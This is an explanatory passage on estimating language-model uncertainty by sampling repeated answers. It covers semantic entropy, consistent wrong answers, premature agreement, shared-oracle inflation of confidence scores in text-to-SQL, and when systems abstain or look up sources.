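Taking more samples gives a better estimate of how often a model produces each answer, but doesn't change those frequencies. Suppose a model gives a certain wrong answer 70 per cent of the time and the right one 30 per cent. The true semantic entropy is 0.61 nats, and a larger sample will give an estimate closer to that figure. But a majority vote among 11 samples picks the wrong answer 92 per cent of the time, and a vote among 101 samples picks it almost every time.

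More samples can reveal rare variation. If a model gives the same wrong answer 95 per cent of the time, ten samples will all agree in 60 per cent of trials, but fifty will all agree in only 8 per cent. But the samples would vary just as much if that answer were right, so the variation does not show whether it is.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested whether wrong samples agree because a model has a fixed preference for certain answers. They estimated the model's preferences on each question from some runs, then simulated independent draws from those preferences to predict agreement in the other runs. For five open-weight models, the simulation reproduced nearly all of the agreement on wrong answers. For GPT-4.1 models, it reproduced 81 to 93 per cent on GPQA and 59 to 78 per cent on AIME. The two groups of models were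 sampled differently, so the difference in results may not be due to the models themselves. Agreement separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.85, which the researchers describe as graded evidence, not certification.

Extra samples also bring diminishing returns. With SelfCheckGPT, going from 4 samples to 20 raised the correlation with human ratings of whole passages only from 0.76 to 0.78. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) estimates semantic entropy from fewer samples by using the probability of each sampled answer as well as the counts. If the first answer has a probability of 0.9, its meaning must have at least that probability, so one sample is enough to suggest that the entropy is low. The estimator starts with a rough estimate of how many meanings are likely and how the probability is spread among them, updates it after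 each sample, and stops once the estimate is precise enough. At equal accuracy, it needed 59 per cent as many samples as the original method. It still misses the same consistent errors, because it estimates the same quantity.

Repeated answers can also agree before the model has settled on one. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment that interrupted a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model partway through mathematics problems and asked for its answer so far. In 134 cases, these early answers agreed with each other but were wrong. Annotators judged that the model had settled on the wrong value in only 24.6 per cent of these cases. They judged that it had not yet reached an answer in 56.7 per cent, and that the format of the request had produced the answers in the rest. Changing the wording of the request can reveal when an answer is premature. Two wordings produced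 the same answer less than half the time early in the reasoning, but 87 per cent of the time near the end.

### Who marks the answers?

A consistency score can look more reliable than it is if the same tool groups the answers and marks them right or wrong. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in models that turn questions into SQL, a language for querying databases. The model writes 50 queries for each question, and a program runs them and groups those that return the same result. The confidence score is the share of queries in the largest group. The usual test then runs the chosen query on the same database and marks it correct if its result matches that of a reference query.

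Two different queries can return the same result by coincidence. For example, in a small company, searches for staff over 60 and for staff hired before 1990 might find the same three people. If one of the queries is wrong, the database still groups it with the right ones, which raises the confidence score, and marks it as correct.

Liu and colleagues compared this with a stricter test that runs each query on several databases. They tried four consistency scores with four models, and in all 16 combinations the score looked better when they used the same databases to group the queries and to mark them as right or wrong. Scores based on the model's token probabilities, which do not use a database, did not show this pattern.

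Two SQL experts then judged the answers of two models. When the stricter databases were used both to group the queries and to check the answers, the grouping improved the AUROC by 8.3 points for one model and 9.2 for the other. When the experts' judgements were used to check the answers instead, the gains were 1.5 and 7.0 points. The researchers had also set a confidence threshold to limit wrong answers to 10 per cent of all questions, but the experts judged the answers wrong for 20.0 and 17.2 per cent of questions.

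The same problem could affect semantic entropy, because researchers often use entailment models both to cluster the answers and to mark them against the reference answer. Li and colleagues, for example, used entailment for both, though they tried exact matching first when marking. Human judgements on a sample of answers would show whether this inflates the scores.

### When to abstain or look something up

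The best use of these scores is to flag unstable claims. When the samples disagree, a system can decline to answer, warn the user, or search for a source. Farquhar and colleagues found that when models refused the questions with the highest entropy, their accuracy on the rest rose. Some of these refusals will be unnecessary, because some questions have many right answers. A well-informed model asked repeatedly to name a river in France can give a different correct answer each time, which produces high entropy.

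Even a claim with a low inconsistency score is worth looking up when a mistake would do serious harm. SelfCheckGPT's judge detected entirely false sentences in mixed passages much more reliably when given a Wikipedia paragraph than when given 20 sampled answers. Looking up only the claims that vary between samples reduces the number of searches, but it leaves errors that the model repeats every time unchecked.

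Sampling repeated answers to decide whether a model needs help also takes a lot of computation. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide, before answering, whether to solve a problem or pass it to a stronger system. On mathematics, Qwen3 4B's decisions scored 0.80 on macro F1, which averages F1 over the two choices, compared with 0.78 for agreement among five answers and 0.75 for semantic entropy. The trained model used about 151 tokens per decision, without first writing five solutions. However, it had learned from problems with known answers, and it scored only 0.64 on science questions.
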